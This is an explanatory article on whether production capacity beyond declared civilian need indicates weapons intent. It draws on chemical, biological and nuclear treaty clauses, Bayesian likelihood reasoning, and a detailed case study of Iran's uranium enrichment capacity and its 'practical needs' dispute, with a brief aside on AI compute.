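# Capacity beyond declared civilian need as an indicator of weapons intent

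## What counts as surplus capacity, and what the treaties say about quantity

Surplus capacity is the productive capacity a state has beyond what its declared civilian purposes justify. Governments and inspectors sometimes treat it as a sign of a hidden weapons programme, because a large excess may serve an undeclared purpose. In 1988 Iraq imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient material on which laboratories grow bacteria. It later said the medium was for hospitals, which by its own figures used less than 200 kg a year. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995) concluded from this mismatch and other evidence that there was a high risk that Iraq had bought the medium to make biological weapons. Similar reasoning appears in disputes over uranium enrichment plants and chemical works, and the computing power used for artificial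 intelligence (AI) is a possible new case.

### Capacity, output, stock and need

Capacity is the amount a plant could produce in a given time if its operators ran it fully. It is a rate, such as tonnes a year for a chemical works or separative work units a year for a uranium enrichment plant. (A separative work unit measures the effort needed to enrich uranium.) Output is the amount the plant produced, and stock is the amount in storage.

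The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, defines production capacity as a plant's yearly potential for making a specific chemical by the process it uses or will use. This equals the nameplate capacity, which is the output reached in one or more test runs under conditions optimized for maximum quantity. If no nameplate figure exists, the definition uses the output calculated by the plant's designers, so a plant can have a capacity before it has made anything. Because each figure applies to one product and one process, a plant that could make two products has a separate capacity for each. For example, the capacity that an owner advertises for a hall of fermenters will cover animal feed but not the anthrax it could also produce.

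Declared need is the output a state says it requires for civilian purposes. An imaginary vaccine plant can make 100 million doses a year. It made 30 million last year and has 10 million in cold storage, and the health ministry puts the country's need at 25 million. The gap between capacity and declared need is 75 million doses a year, regardless of how much the plant has made or stored. Some of that gap is probably justified, since machines break down, populations grow and epidemics arrive unexpectedly. The surplus is what remains after a reasonable margin, though people can disagree about both the margin and the need.

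By these definitions, Iraq's growth medium was a surplus stock of an input. The United Nations inspectors' plans listed stocks of micro-organisms and growth media as one item to monitor and production capacity, meaning fermenters and incubators, as another. A surplus stock is easier to interpret in one respect, because somebody bought a particular quantity of a perishable material and presumably meant to use it, whereas an oversized plant may run at a quarter of its capacity for its whole life. However, a plant can go on producing for decades after a stock would have run out.

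Much of the relevant technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and weapons purposes. The types of growth medium that Iraq bought can be used for hospital diagnosis or vaccine production as well as for making a biological weapon. When the inspectors listed the kinds of places in Iraq where equipment of concern might be found, they included university laboratories, vaccine plants, breweries, distilleries and crop sprayers, and they ended up monitoring about 80 sites. Most countries brew beer, so the presence of a fermenter is weak evidence of weapons intent, and quantity is one of the few other indicators available.

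### Ability, option and decision

A surplus might show that a state is able to make weapons. It might show that the state wants to keep that ability in case its security worsens, a policy nuclear specialists call hedging. Or it might show weapons intent, which is a decision by the state's leaders to make weapons or to put the capability to some other prohibited or military use.

People easily confuse the ability to make weapons, the option to make them and the decision to make them, partly because the building looks the same from outside in all three cases. A state under suspicion can also exploit these distinctions by admitting to one and denying another. Iraq told the inspectors that it had run a basic military research programme on three kinds of bacteria from 1986 to 1990, with ten staff who produced ten papers, and that nobody had decided on the programme's longer-term direction by the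 time it ended. Iraq thus admitted some ability, left the option vague and denied the decision. The inspectors rejected this account because it did not explain large purchases and much of the construction. Even so, they wrote of a "high risk" that Iraq had bought the materials for a banned purpose, which is a judgement of probability rather than a finding that they had seen the decision itself.

The distinction between being able to build nuclear weapons and deciding to build them also matters legally. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most states to manufacture or acquire nuclear weapons, but it does not ban the expertise needed to make them. A government that develops only that expertise is probably complying, although lawyers can dispute how early "manufacture" begins. An observer who infers a decision from evidence of ability alone may therefore accuse a state of a breach it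 has not committed.

### Quantity as a test of purpose

International law already treats quantity as evidence of purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, and nearly every state has since joined. It went further than the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned only the use of biological weapons. A flat ban on dangerous microbes would have ended vaccine research and much of ordinary medicine. Article I, as quoted in *Biological Weapons Convention* by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), therefore forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain microbes and toxins of "types and in quantities that have no justification" for disease prevention, protection or some other peaceful purpose.

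The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar clause but reverses the logic. Under Article II.1(a), every toxic chemical, and every precursor (a chemical used to make a toxic one), is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose. The exemption holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and domestic riot control. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, a US government commentary on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a chemical must pass both the test of intention and the test of type and quantity. The commentary gives an example for type: police may use toxic chemicals, but nobody may use nerve gas to catch escaping prisoners. It also explains that the definition is broad so that it covers chemicals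 no one has yet invented. The treaty's lists of known agents, called Schedules, guide inspections but do not limit the definition.

Under these clauses, holding an excessive quantity is itself a breach, not just evidence of intent. A state that holds a tonne of anthrax and has a peaceful use for only a gram violates the biological convention, whether or not anyone can show what it meant to do with the rest. The accuser must still establish how much the peaceful purpose requires, and neither clause contains a method for working that out.

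Both clauses apply to agents and chemicals, and neither limits the size of a plant. The biological convention's second paragraph covers only equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", which does not describe a fermenter. A state could build ten times the fermentation capacity its industry could ever use without breaching Article I, as long as it never held an unjustified quantity of a dangerous organism or made a weapon. Excess capacity alone is therefore only evidence of a possible breach.

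The chemical convention has two narrow exceptions to this. One is in its definition of a chemical weapons production facility, which states must declare and destroy. The definition covers equipment for the last stage of making any chemical on Schedule 1, the list of traditional warfare agents and their key precursors. It also covers equipment for the last stage of making any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and for which the country has no permitted use above one tonne a year. Plants with a capacity below one tonne a year are exempt, and there are a few further exemptions. Otherwise, a plant counts as a weapons plant if it can make a tonne or more a year of such a chemical when the whole country has less than a tonne of lawful use for it. This is very nearly a surplus-capacity test, and it applies to plants designed or built for the work even if they never ran.

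The other exception is for the small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals that states may keep for research, medicine and protection. The treaty sets numerical limits, which appear in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. A state may hold no more than one tonne in total at any time and acquire no more than one tonne in a year. It may have a single small-scale production facility, whose production lines cannot run continuously. The facility's reaction vessels may hold at most 100 litres each and 500 litres in total, not counting vessels of five litres or less. Each year, the state must declare how much it expects to make in the next. Certain other sites may make up to 10 kg a year, and inspectors check that the quantities at these sites are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose".

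A treaty can limit plant size, down to the volume of a vessel. The drafters could do this for nerve agents because they have almost no civilian use, which made it possible to set a figure for civilian need and be confident that no legitimate industry would outgrow it. No one could set such a limit for chlorine, because ordinary industry consumes it in enormous amounts.

### Nuclear plant and nuclear plans

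Uranium enrichment is closer to chlorine than to nerve gas because the same centrifuges can prepare fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* sets no limit on how much enrichment a state may do. Article II forbids states without nuclear weapons to make or acquire them. Article III obliges those states to accept safeguards, meaning inspection and accounting, on their nuclear material. Article IV protects an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, provided that states exercise it in conformity with Article II. Purpose therefore matters as much in the NPT as in the other two treaties, but no clause in the NPT ties purpose to an amount. A state with one reactor could build enough centrifuges to fuel thirty, declare them all,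 and keep its uranium under inspection without breaking any explicit rule in the treaty.

An older document, the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), does contain a test of need, but only for material. The IAEA carries out nuclear inspections, and its statute opened for signature in October 1956. Article XII.A.5 lets the agency require a member to deposit with it any plutonium and similar material, recovered or produced as a by-product, that exceeds what the member needs for research or for its reactors, "in order to prevent stockpiling". This applies only to projects that the agency supports or where the parties have asked for its safeguards. The test counts only reactors that the member has specified and that are "existing or under construction". A government therefore cannot use reactors it merely plans to build to justify keeping material under this article, an argument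 that has since caused a great deal of trouble.

The Additional Protocol, a supplement to a state's safeguards agreement, introduced a duty to declare future nuclear plans. The IAEA's governing board approved the model text on 15 May 1997, and the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997) gives its purpose as improving the chance of detecting clandestine nuclear activities. Each state chooses whether to join, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Iran and the Additional Protocol* (2015) points out. Article 2.a.(x) requires states that join to declare their "general plans for the succeeding ten-year period" for developing their nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from uranium mining to waste storage. They must declare both government and private plans once the responsible authorities have approved them, and report any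 changes every year.

Inspectors can use those declarations to compare what a state is building with what it has said it will need. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), which is non-binding advice to states, describes the aim as assurance that the present programme is "generally consistent" with the declared plans. The agency also compares exports of nuclear equipment with the declared programmes of the states concerned, looking for infrastructure that could support activities outside them. A mismatch leads to questions and requests for clarification, but it isn't a violation, and the protocol sets no numerical limit on the size of a plant.

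Declared plans also change, as an example in the guidelines shows. An invented country called Ruritania first declares plans for a power station with three reactors of about 1,200 megawatts each. In its first annual update, it cuts the station to two reactors of 1,300 megawatts each, so the planned capacity that will need fuel falls from about 3,600 megawatts to 2,600. If Ruritania had started building an enrichment plant to match the original station, it would now have a surplus without having been dishonest. Real nuclear programmes shrink and fall behind schedule fairly often, and a need declared ten years ahead is always partly a forecast.

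In November 2013, Iran reached an interim deal with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States (the E3/EU+3) that finally linked enrichment capacity to need. The *Joint Plan of Action* (E3/EU+3 and Iran, 2013) looks forward to a final agreement on an enrichment programme with "mutually agreed parameters consistent with practical needs". It lists limits on capacity separately from limits on stocks of enriched uranium. Hibbs (2014), in *Revisiting Enrichment for Bushehr*, called "practical needs" the benchmark that the deal had set for Iran's future capacity, but the deal does not define the phrase, and the two sides would interpret it very differently. The limits were also to be temporary. Once Iran had carried out the final agreement for its full term, the other parties would treat its programme like that of any other NPT member without nuclear weapons, under the ordinary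 rule, which sets no ceiling.

### Computing power

Computing power for AI is usually called compute. Engineers measure it in chips, electrical power, or total arithmetic operations, each of which is one FLOP. Training compute is used to create or improve an AI model, and inference compute is used to run the finished model. Both training and inference take place on clusters, which are groups of AI chips connected so that they can work on one task. Like a chemical plant, a cluster has a capacity, which is the number of operations it could perform in a given time at full use. It is also dual-use, since the same chips can serve a shopping website or a military laboratory.

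No treaty yet sets a permitted quantity of compute, though the idea of limits on advanced AI has supporters. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that it is possible to constrain how companies develop and deploy the most capable systems, with verification and independent audits. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive and president proposed that laboratories agree on how far their systems may surpass people, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. Such a limit would apply to what AI systems can do, so a state could respect it while owning any number of chips.

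## The argument from surplus to intent, premise by premise

An observer who sees a large plant and suspects a hidden weapons programme is relying on five premises:

1. The observer has measured the plant's capacity correctly.
2. The observer has estimated the civilian need correctly.
3. Capacity greatly exceeds that need.
4. Innocent causes rarely produce such an excess.
5. A weapons programme often would.

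Therefore a weapons purpose is more probable than it was before anyone noticed the excess.

This conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because a rise in probability from 1% to 3% would satisfy it. Evidence of this kind also never provides certainty. Wolf made that point in *Looking Backward and Forward* about Colin Powell's presentation on Iraq to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003, arguing that even strong circumstantial clues could at most make it more likely than not that Iraq had banned weapons.

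### What would defeat each premise

Premise 1 fails if the observer misjudges capacity. A satellite photograph shows the size of a hall but not how many machines it holds or how well they run, so an estimate based on a full hall of working centrifuges will probably be too high. Estimates can also be too low, especially if the state has a second plant that nobody has found. The known plant may then match civilian need while the state's total capacity exceeds it.

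The need in premise 2 is harder to estimate, because it depends on forecasts and on policy. In the conference paper *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, Fuhrmann (2015) argues that plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium make economic sense only for a country that has, or intends to have, a sizeable nuclear power industry. Other countries would do better to import their fuel. By that standard, a country with one reactor needs no enrichment capacity, so even a small plant is surplus. But a government that fears an embargo may want its own supply whatever it costs, and its need is then the amount its reactor uses. The two estimates differ over whether security of supply counts as a need, which can't be settled by measurement.

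Premise 3 is mostly arithmetic, and the word "greatly" allows for errors in the estimates of capacity and need. Suppose an observer estimates that a plant can make 100 units a year against a need of 50, but the capacity figure could be off by 30% either way and the need by 50%. The true ratio of capacity to need could then be anywhere from 0.9 to 5.2, so there may be no surplus at all. If the estimated need is 10 units, the same errors still leave capacity at more than four times the need. Iraq's growth medium easily met this premise, since the imports would have been about 20 years' supply even if hospitals had needed ten times what Iraq declared.

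Testing premise 4 requires a comparison group of states that overbuilt without having a weapons programme. These states are easy to overlook because an oversized plant that never led to a weapon rarely gets much attention. They may have built for prestige or to support an industry. How often states with a surplus stayed unarmed is a historical question. If "weapons purpose" means a decision to build a bomb, the group also includes states that want only to keep that option open. Such states have a good reason to own spare capacity, so the more of them there are, the more weakly a surplus supports the inference that a state has decided to build a bomb.

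Premise 5 fails if weapons work needs little capacity compared with civilian work. If a weapons programme needs 2% of a large industry's output, it can take that share without building anything extra. People also tend to mistake premise 5 for the whole argument. Both parts of the claim "A bomb programme would need a plant like this, and here is the plant" may be true and still prove very little, because the claim leaves out how many other states would have built the same plant.

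### How far a surplus should move the estimate

The likelihood ratio combines premises 4 and 5 in one number. It is the probability of seeing a surplus if a hidden programme exists, divided by the probability of seeing a surplus if no such programme exists. A ratio of 1 leaves the observer's estimate unchanged, and a higher ratio makes the surplus a better indicator.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of states of some kind have a hidden programme (the base rate), and that a surplus is visible in 80% of the states with a programme and 10% of those without one. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 10, or 8. Out of 1,000 such states, 50 have a programme, and 40 of those show a surplus. Of the 950 without a programme, 95 also show a surplus. In total, 135 states show a surplus, so the probability that a state with a visible surplus has a programme is 40/135, or about 30%.

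The same answer comes from a rule about odds:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

A base rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 8 gives odds of 8 to 19, which is again a probability of about 30%. The surplus makes a weapons programme about six times as probable, but the state still probably doesn't have one.

If half of the innocent states show a surplus, the ratio falls to 1.6. The surplus group now contains 475 innocent states and the same 40 guilty ones, so the probability of guilt is about 8%, hardly above the 5% the observer started with. The suspect plant is the same in both cases, and the probability differs only because more innocent states have a surplus.

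Better evidence for premise 4 usually raises the probability more than better evidence for premise 5. In the original example, if every state with a programme showed a surplus, instead of 80% of them, the probability would rise only from 30% to 34%. If the share of innocent states with a surplus fell from 10% to 5%, it would rise to 46%. For the probability to pass 50%, the ratio between the two shares would have to be above 19, so only about 4% of innocent states could show a surplus. The result also depends on the base rate. With a base rate of 30%, the original ratio of 8 gives a probability of 77%, so observers who begin with different views of a country can reasonably reach very different conclusions.

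Mistakes about capacity and need (premises 1 and 2) lower the ratio too, because they lead observers to report surpluses that don't exist. Suppose observers notice every real surplus but also wrongly report one in a fifth of the states that have none. They would then report surpluses in 84% of states with a programme and 28% of states without one. The ratio would drop from 8 to 3, and the probability of a programme after a reported surplus would be about 14%.

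### When there is no surplus to see

If a surplus raises the probability that a state has a programme, the absence of a surplus must lower it. In the original example, 10 of the 50 states with a programme have no surplus, as do 855 of the 950 states without one. An observer who looks for a surplus and finds none should therefore cut the estimate from 5% to about 1%, and anyone who treats a surplus as alarming should accept that reassurance.

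The absence of a surplus gives little reassurance when a state can hide a weapons programme inside a large industry. If only 20% of states with a programme show a surplus, finding none lowers the probability of a programme from 5% to 4.5%.

| Illustrative case (base rate 5%) | Surplus visible, states with a programme | Surplus visible, states without | Likelihood ratio of a surplus | Probability if surplus seen | Probability if none seen |
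|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus is rare among innocent states | 80% | 10% | 8 | 30% | 1.2% |
| Surplus is common among innocent states | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 8% | 2.1% |
| Programme can hide in a large industry | 20% | 10% | 2 | 10% | 4.5% |

A state can prepare a nuclear explosion using infrastructure that outsiders already accept as civilian, as India did. Fuhrmann recounts that a US State Department telegram of July 1972 acknowledged India's advanced nuclear infrastructure but reported that India had no current plans for nuclear weapons. India was already working towards a test, and it set off a nuclear explosion two years later.

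### Which technologies allow a programme to hide

Vaynman and Volpe observe in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, so the label by itself explains little. They instead propose comparing technologies on two measures.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions differ in appearance, development and deployment, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other. Distinguishability can change over time. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space and missile programmes shared boosters and launch sites. By 1971 it could easily tell the programmes apart, mainly because the Soviet Union had moved its missiles into silos while its space rockets had grown larger.

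The other measure is integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated, unlike expensive ones with a few special uses. Vaynman and Volpe argue that integration makes inspection risky for the inspected state. An inspector checking one drone factory for banned models may learn a great deal about the country's other drones, while an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about the country's tanks.

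Vaynman and Volpe applied the two measures to 24 weapons technologies and compared the results with the record of arms control. Nuclear technology has low distinguishability and low integration. States could not tell peaceful from military work at a distance, but they could tolerate intrusive inspections and agreed to them. Chemical technology is similar on the military side, though it is used throughout civilian industry, and it too has a treaty with intrusive inspections. Space technology since 1970 has been hard to distinguish and highly integrated. Vaynman and Volpe call that combination a "dead zone", because states will not accept the inspections an agreement would need. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. They also place biotechnology since 1953 in the dead zone, and although it has a treaty, the treaty has no verification system.

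The paper is about arms control, not inference from surplus, but its measures bear on the five premises. Low distinguishability leads people to count capacity, but high civilian integration makes the count less useful. When a technology has thousands of users in dozens of industries, the civilian need is hard to estimate (premise 2) and a weapons programme can take what it wants without leaving an excess (premise 5). If states also refuse inspections, outsiders will struggle to measure capacity (premise 1). The inference should therefore work best for a technology like uranium enrichment, whose military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish but which has so few civilian customers that an analyst can list them. It should work worse in biotechnology, where the possible customers include hospitals, farms and breweries.

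Vaynman and Volpe expect AI systems to fall into the dead zone, because the signs of military use would be hidden in a system's code and states would not want to show that code to a rival. They did not score AI chips, since their data set leaves out components such as microprocessors, as well as the means of production. But they say that most of the technologies they excluded would count as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. If that holds for AI chips, surplus compute would be a weaker indicator than surplus centrifuges, though counting the chips in a large cluster may be easier than interpreting code.

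### A state that chooses both numbers

A government chooses both how much capacity to build and how much civilian need to declare, and it knows that others will compare the two. The calculations so far have left out these choices and treated surplus as a symptom that a state seeking weapons either shows or doesn't.

A state that has one power reactor and wants enough enrichment capacity for a bomb could build the plant and leave the excess visible. It could also announce a plan for twelve more reactors, and the plant would then no longer be too big and might even look too small. The announcement is easy to make, and if the reactors never appear, the government can blame its budget. Fuhrmann argues more generally that observers learn little when a state says its programme is peaceful, because states that want bombs have the same reason to say so as states that want electricity.

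Suppose that three-quarters of the guilty states that would have shown a surplus inflate their declared need enough to hide it. The share of guilty states with a visible surplus then falls from 80% to 20%, as in the last row of the table. If nearly all of them do this, so that only 5% of guilty states show a surplus, the ratio drops to 0.5 and a surplus becomes slight evidence of innocence. When every competent cheat has prepared a cover story, a state with an obvious, unexplained surplus is more likely to be one that planned badly.

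The remedy is to compare capacity with an observer's independent estimate of need instead of the declared need. The IAEA's statute takes a similar approach to stocks of nuclear material, counting only reactors that exist or are under construction. A state can still defeat such a test, but only by starting to build reactors. The observer will also sometimes accuse an honest government whose reactors are only behind schedule.

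### Signal or index

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the American political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. This distinction helps explain why built facilities persuade better than an announcement. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* (2000) summarises signals as statements of intention that an actor can make "on the cheap", and indices as evidence of expected behaviour that is too burdensome to fake or too much a part of what the actor is. A promise of friendship is a signal, and disbanding an army would be an index. Jervis also studied how states manipulate indices, so the difference between the two is one of degree.

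Surplus capacity is the gap between a physical plant and a stated need, so it is part index and part signal. The plant is close to an index because it is expensive and a state that wants the capacity has to build it somewhere. The declared need is a signal, and the surplus is only as hard to fake as that declaration. A suspect state will normally want to make the surplus look smaller, which it can do by overstating its need, so finding no surplus is less trustworthy than finding one. If the observer replaces the declaration with a count of working reactors or hospital patients, the surplus comes much nearer to being an index.

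A plant's cost shows that the government badly wanted the plant, but not why. The expense reveals weapons intent only if a government without that intent would be unwilling to pay it, which is premise 4. Fuhrmann suggests that heavy investment in nuclear power might instead reassure other states, because a state that wanted only bombs would probably not pay for a fleet of reactors. Yet in Fuhrmann's data, such investment had no statistical relationship with whether states able to make bomb material became targets in military disputes. Being targeted is an indirect measure of what foreign governments believed, but the result gives no sign that they were reassured.

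Observers also have to agree on what an index indicates. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) gives the example of unrest inside a rival state. People who think that governments start wars to distract their citizens will read the unrest as a warning of aggression, while people who reject that theory will ignore it. Reading surplus capacity as a sign of weapons intent likewise depends on the theory that governments rarely build what they don't need. Observers who know state-owned industries well may doubt that theory, because such industries sometimes build more than they need.

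Yarhi-Milo also examined how American and British officials judged Soviet and Nazi German intentions, using more than 30,000 archival documents. The cases fitted the view that intelligence agencies rely on what they are best at counting, usually military hardware, while political leaders give more weight to vivid impressions, such as those from personal meetings. Because agencies can count capacity, analysts may give it more weight than its likelihood ratio deserves. Prior beliefs can also distort how officials read the evidence. Under the rule of odds, evidence against a belief always weakens it at least a little, but Yarhi-Milo argues that officials who already distrust a rival may dismiss even costly reassurance as a trick. Such an official would treat a surplus as proof of a weapons programme, and would also treat a plant of exactly the right size as proof that the programme was well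 hidden.

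## Iran's enrichment programme and the difficulty of stating a need

Iran's enrichment capacity, measured in separative work units (SWU), was too small to keep its one large power reactor, at Bushehr on the Persian Gulf, in fuel. The country is nonetheless commonly described as having built far more capacity than its civilian reactors could use. In February 2025, four months before Israel and the United States bombed its plants, Iran could have performed about 58,800 SWU a year by running every installed centrifuge. A single large power reactor uses roughly 100,000 SWU a year. The same centrifuges could have made material for several bombs a year.

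### The arithmetic of separative work

A centrifuge plant takes in uranium (the feed) and splits it into a small stream with more uranium-235 (the product) and a large stream with less (the tails). Write xp, xf and xw for the fraction of uranium-235 in the product, feed and tails. The plant neither makes nor destroys uranium-235, so each kilogram of product requires F kilograms of feed and leaves W kilograms of tails:

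F = (xp − xw) / (xf − xw)

W = F − 1

The work per kilogram of product is then:

SWU = V(xp) + W × V(xw) − F × V(xf), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the uranium approaches purity in either one. The formula therefore measures how much better separated the isotopes are after processing than before.

The calculation for a bomb uses a product of 90% uranium-235, natural feed at 0.711% and tails at 0.3%. Each kilogram of product requires 218.25 kg of feed (F) and leaves 217.25 kg of tails (W). V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, which gives a total of about 193 SWU per kilogram of product. At the commonly assumed 25 kg per weapon, one bomb takes about 4,800 SWU. Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, reached nearly the same result with a calculator published by the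 enrichment company URENCO.

A power reactor needs far more uranium than a bomb, but each kilogram takes much less enrichment work. By the same formula, uranium enriched to 4% takes about 5.3 SWU per kilogram. *Iran's Centrifuges and Bushehr* (Hibbs, 2014) puts the Bushehr reactor's yearly refuelling at about 100,000 SWU, which corresponds to about 19 tonnes of 4% uranium. A bomb therefore takes about a twentieth of the enrichment work needed for a year's fuel.

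*Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2025) estimates Iran's installed capacity at 58,763 SWU a year. That is 59% of what the Bushehr reactor needs, or enough to enrich natural uranium for 12 bombs a year. About 43,800 SWU of this capacity was in use at the time, enough for nine bombs a year.

This asymmetry makes size alone ambiguous. Any plant that can fuel a reactor can also supply an arsenal, so a large plant could serve either purpose. A plant meant only for bombs can be small enough to look like a pilot project. Iran built its Fordow plant in secret to hold about 3,000 centrifuges. If these were first-generation IR-1s, at about 0.8 SWU a year each, the plant's capacity would have been about 2,400 SWU a year, or 2% of what Bushehr uses. Comparing that capacity with civilian need would have shown no surplus. The secrecy and the site,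 a tunnel complex on a military base, were better clues. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran*, documents from Iran's own nuclear archive show that the military began the project in about 2002 to make weapons-grade uranium.

The plan was for Fordow to start from low-enriched uranium, which cuts the work considerably. Scaling Iran Watch's figures to 25 kg of 90% uranium gives:

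| Starting material | SWU still needed | Share of the full work |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 4,870 | 100% |
| Uranium enriched up to 5% | 1,500 | 31% |
| Uranium enriched up to 60% | 140 | 3% |

Most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb comes early, because natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 5% enrichment, 19 atoms of uranium-238 remain for each atom of uranium-235, and at 60% there is less than one. A state with a stock of reactor fuel in gas form has therefore done more than two-thirds of the enrichment work for a bomb and needs correspondingly less capacity to finish.

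### "Practical needs" in 2014

The interim deal of November 2013 tied Iran's future enrichment to its "practical needs". The Iran Primer's *Latest on Nuke Talks* (2014) quotes Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, as saying on 7 July 2014 that the West wanted Iran to accept 10,000 SWU, while Iranian officials said it needed 190,000. He called the larger figure an "absolute need", though perhaps not one for the next five years.

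A week later the quasi-official website NuclearEnergy.ir published the calculation behind the figure. According to The Iran Primer's summary, *Iran's Practical Nuclear Needs*, Bushehr would require 190,738 SWU once its Russian fuel contract expired in 2021, and the Tehran Research Reactor, which makes medical isotopes, would require 830 SWU.

The Bushehr figure is nearly twice Hibbs's estimate for the same reactor. Some of the gap could have a legitimate explanation, because the enrichment work required depends on how much uranium-235 is left in the tails. A country short of uranium might reasonably extract more uranium-235 from each tonne, and cutting the tails from 0.3% to 0.2% raises the work for 4% fuel by about a quarter. But that would raise 100,000 SWU only to about 124,000. King's College London's *How big is 190,000 SWU?* (2014) called the 190,000 figure odd because it was too high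 for Bushehr alone and much too low for the five to 20 reactors Iranian officials had spoken of. It may have been an opening position in negotiations. It was also small by world standards. The Eurodif plant in France, which closed in 2012, had a capacity of 10.8 million SWU.

The two sides could not easily agree on capacity either, since most of the public argument was about numbers of centrifuges, and estimates of each machine's output varied. Iran's nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, said the IR-1 produced less than two SWU a year, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Atomic Chief Outlines Country's Enrichment Need in TV Interview* (2014). King's College London assumed one. The World Nuclear Association gives 0.71 for most of the machines then running. Khamenei's 190,000 SWU could mean anything from a little over 100,000 centrifuges to well over 200,000.

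Hibbs's main objection was that Bushehr did not need Iranian fuel. Article 5 of a 1992 agreement between Russia and Iran committed Russian organisations to supply the plant with finished fuel for its entire lifespan. But the contract in force covered only the first ten years, so Iran could say it would need its own fuel from 2021. In November 2014 the two countries signed a protocol for up to eight more reactors, which Russia was also to supply with fuel for as long as they operated.

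Iran also could not have turned enriched uranium into fuel that Bushehr could use. The reactor burns precisely made assemblies of fuel rods, and Russia owned the design. Iran had no licence to copy it and no quality-assurance programme for power-reactor fuel. Hibbs argued that Russia would never let Iran load home-made assemblies without safety assurances and liability cover. NuclearEnergy.ir replied that slight changes to the design would settle the legal problem and that Iran could test the fuel in its research reactor. This does not settle who would carry the risk of using the fuel in a Russian-built power station. Iran did have some experience of making fuel on a smaller scale. By late 2015 it had made 39 assemblies for the Tehran reactor, containing 51.5 kg of uranium.

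Whether Iran had a surplus depends mostly on whether an observer accepts Bushehr as part of the need:

| Need counted | SWU a year | Iran's capacity in February 2025, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's stated figure of 2014 | 190,000 | 0.3 |
| Bushehr, on Hibbs's estimate | 100,000 | 0.6 |
| Tehran reactor plus the unfinished Arak reactor, at the high estimate | 3,200 | 19 |
| Tehran reactor alone | 830 | 71 |

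No refinement of the SWU formula would settle which row to use. It depends on how far a government may reasonably distrust its supplier.

Robert Einhorn, a former US negotiator, objected to Iran's figure for another reason. He accepted that Iran had practical needs but thought they were limited in the near term, and told Al-Monitor (2014) that enrichment capacity was the hardest single issue in the talks. He was concerned about breakout time, which is how long Iran would take to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned its commitments. Producing that much from natural uranium takes roughly 4,800 SWU. A plant with a capacity of 10,000 SWU a year would therefore need about six months, one with the 100,000 SWU a year that Bushehr uses would need under three weeks, and one with Khamenei's 190,000 SWU a year would need about nine days. Slavin (2014) reported in *Princeton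 experts propose possible solution on Iran centrifuges* that some US experts wanted to limit Iran to 4,000 IR-1s, which would supply only about 3% of the enrichment Bushehr needs.

Iran based its figure on how much fuel a reactor burns, while the United States based its figure on how much warning it wanted, so no single number could have met both demands. Both sides could cite the phrase "practical needs" because the deal did not specify whose needs or when.

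Some outsiders looked for a way around this. Hibbs suggested letting Iran start at about 10,000 SWU and ship the product to Russia, which would make it into fuel for Bushehr and receive compensation for lost sales. Iran's allowance would then grow as it answered inspectors' questions. A former Iranian nuclear spokesman and three Princeton physicists proposed replacing the 10,000 working IR-1s with 2,000 newer machines with the same total capacity, and exploring a multinational plant for the longer term. Einhorn rejected their draft because it accepted the premise that Iran should be able to fuel Bushehr from 2021. LobeLog's *When Negotiating With Iran, Mind the Russians* pointed out that Russia could strengthen that premise at any time by agreeing to share fuel fabrication, which would give Iran a real use for 10,000 SWU a year, and eventually 100,000 or more.

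The 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action followed the American measure. It capped the main plant at Natanz at 5,060 working IR-1 centrifuges, or about 4,000 SWU, and its limits were meant to keep breakout at a year or more for at least a decade. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) quotes a State Department official calling the breakout timeline useful for structuring the talks and for selling the deal politically. Hibbs had warned that the timeline might not measure the threat very well, since states seeking the bomb have mostly used secret, dedicated plants instead of diverting declared ones.

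### The 60% stockpile

Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% is much harder to explain by civilian need than its centrifuges are. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to less than 5%, and the Tehran Research Reactor uses just under 20%. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement in May 2018. Iran began exceeding the agreement's limits in July 2019 and started enriching to 60% in April 2021. In February 2025, the IAEA described Iran as the only state without nuclear weapons that was producing and accumulating highly enriched uranium.

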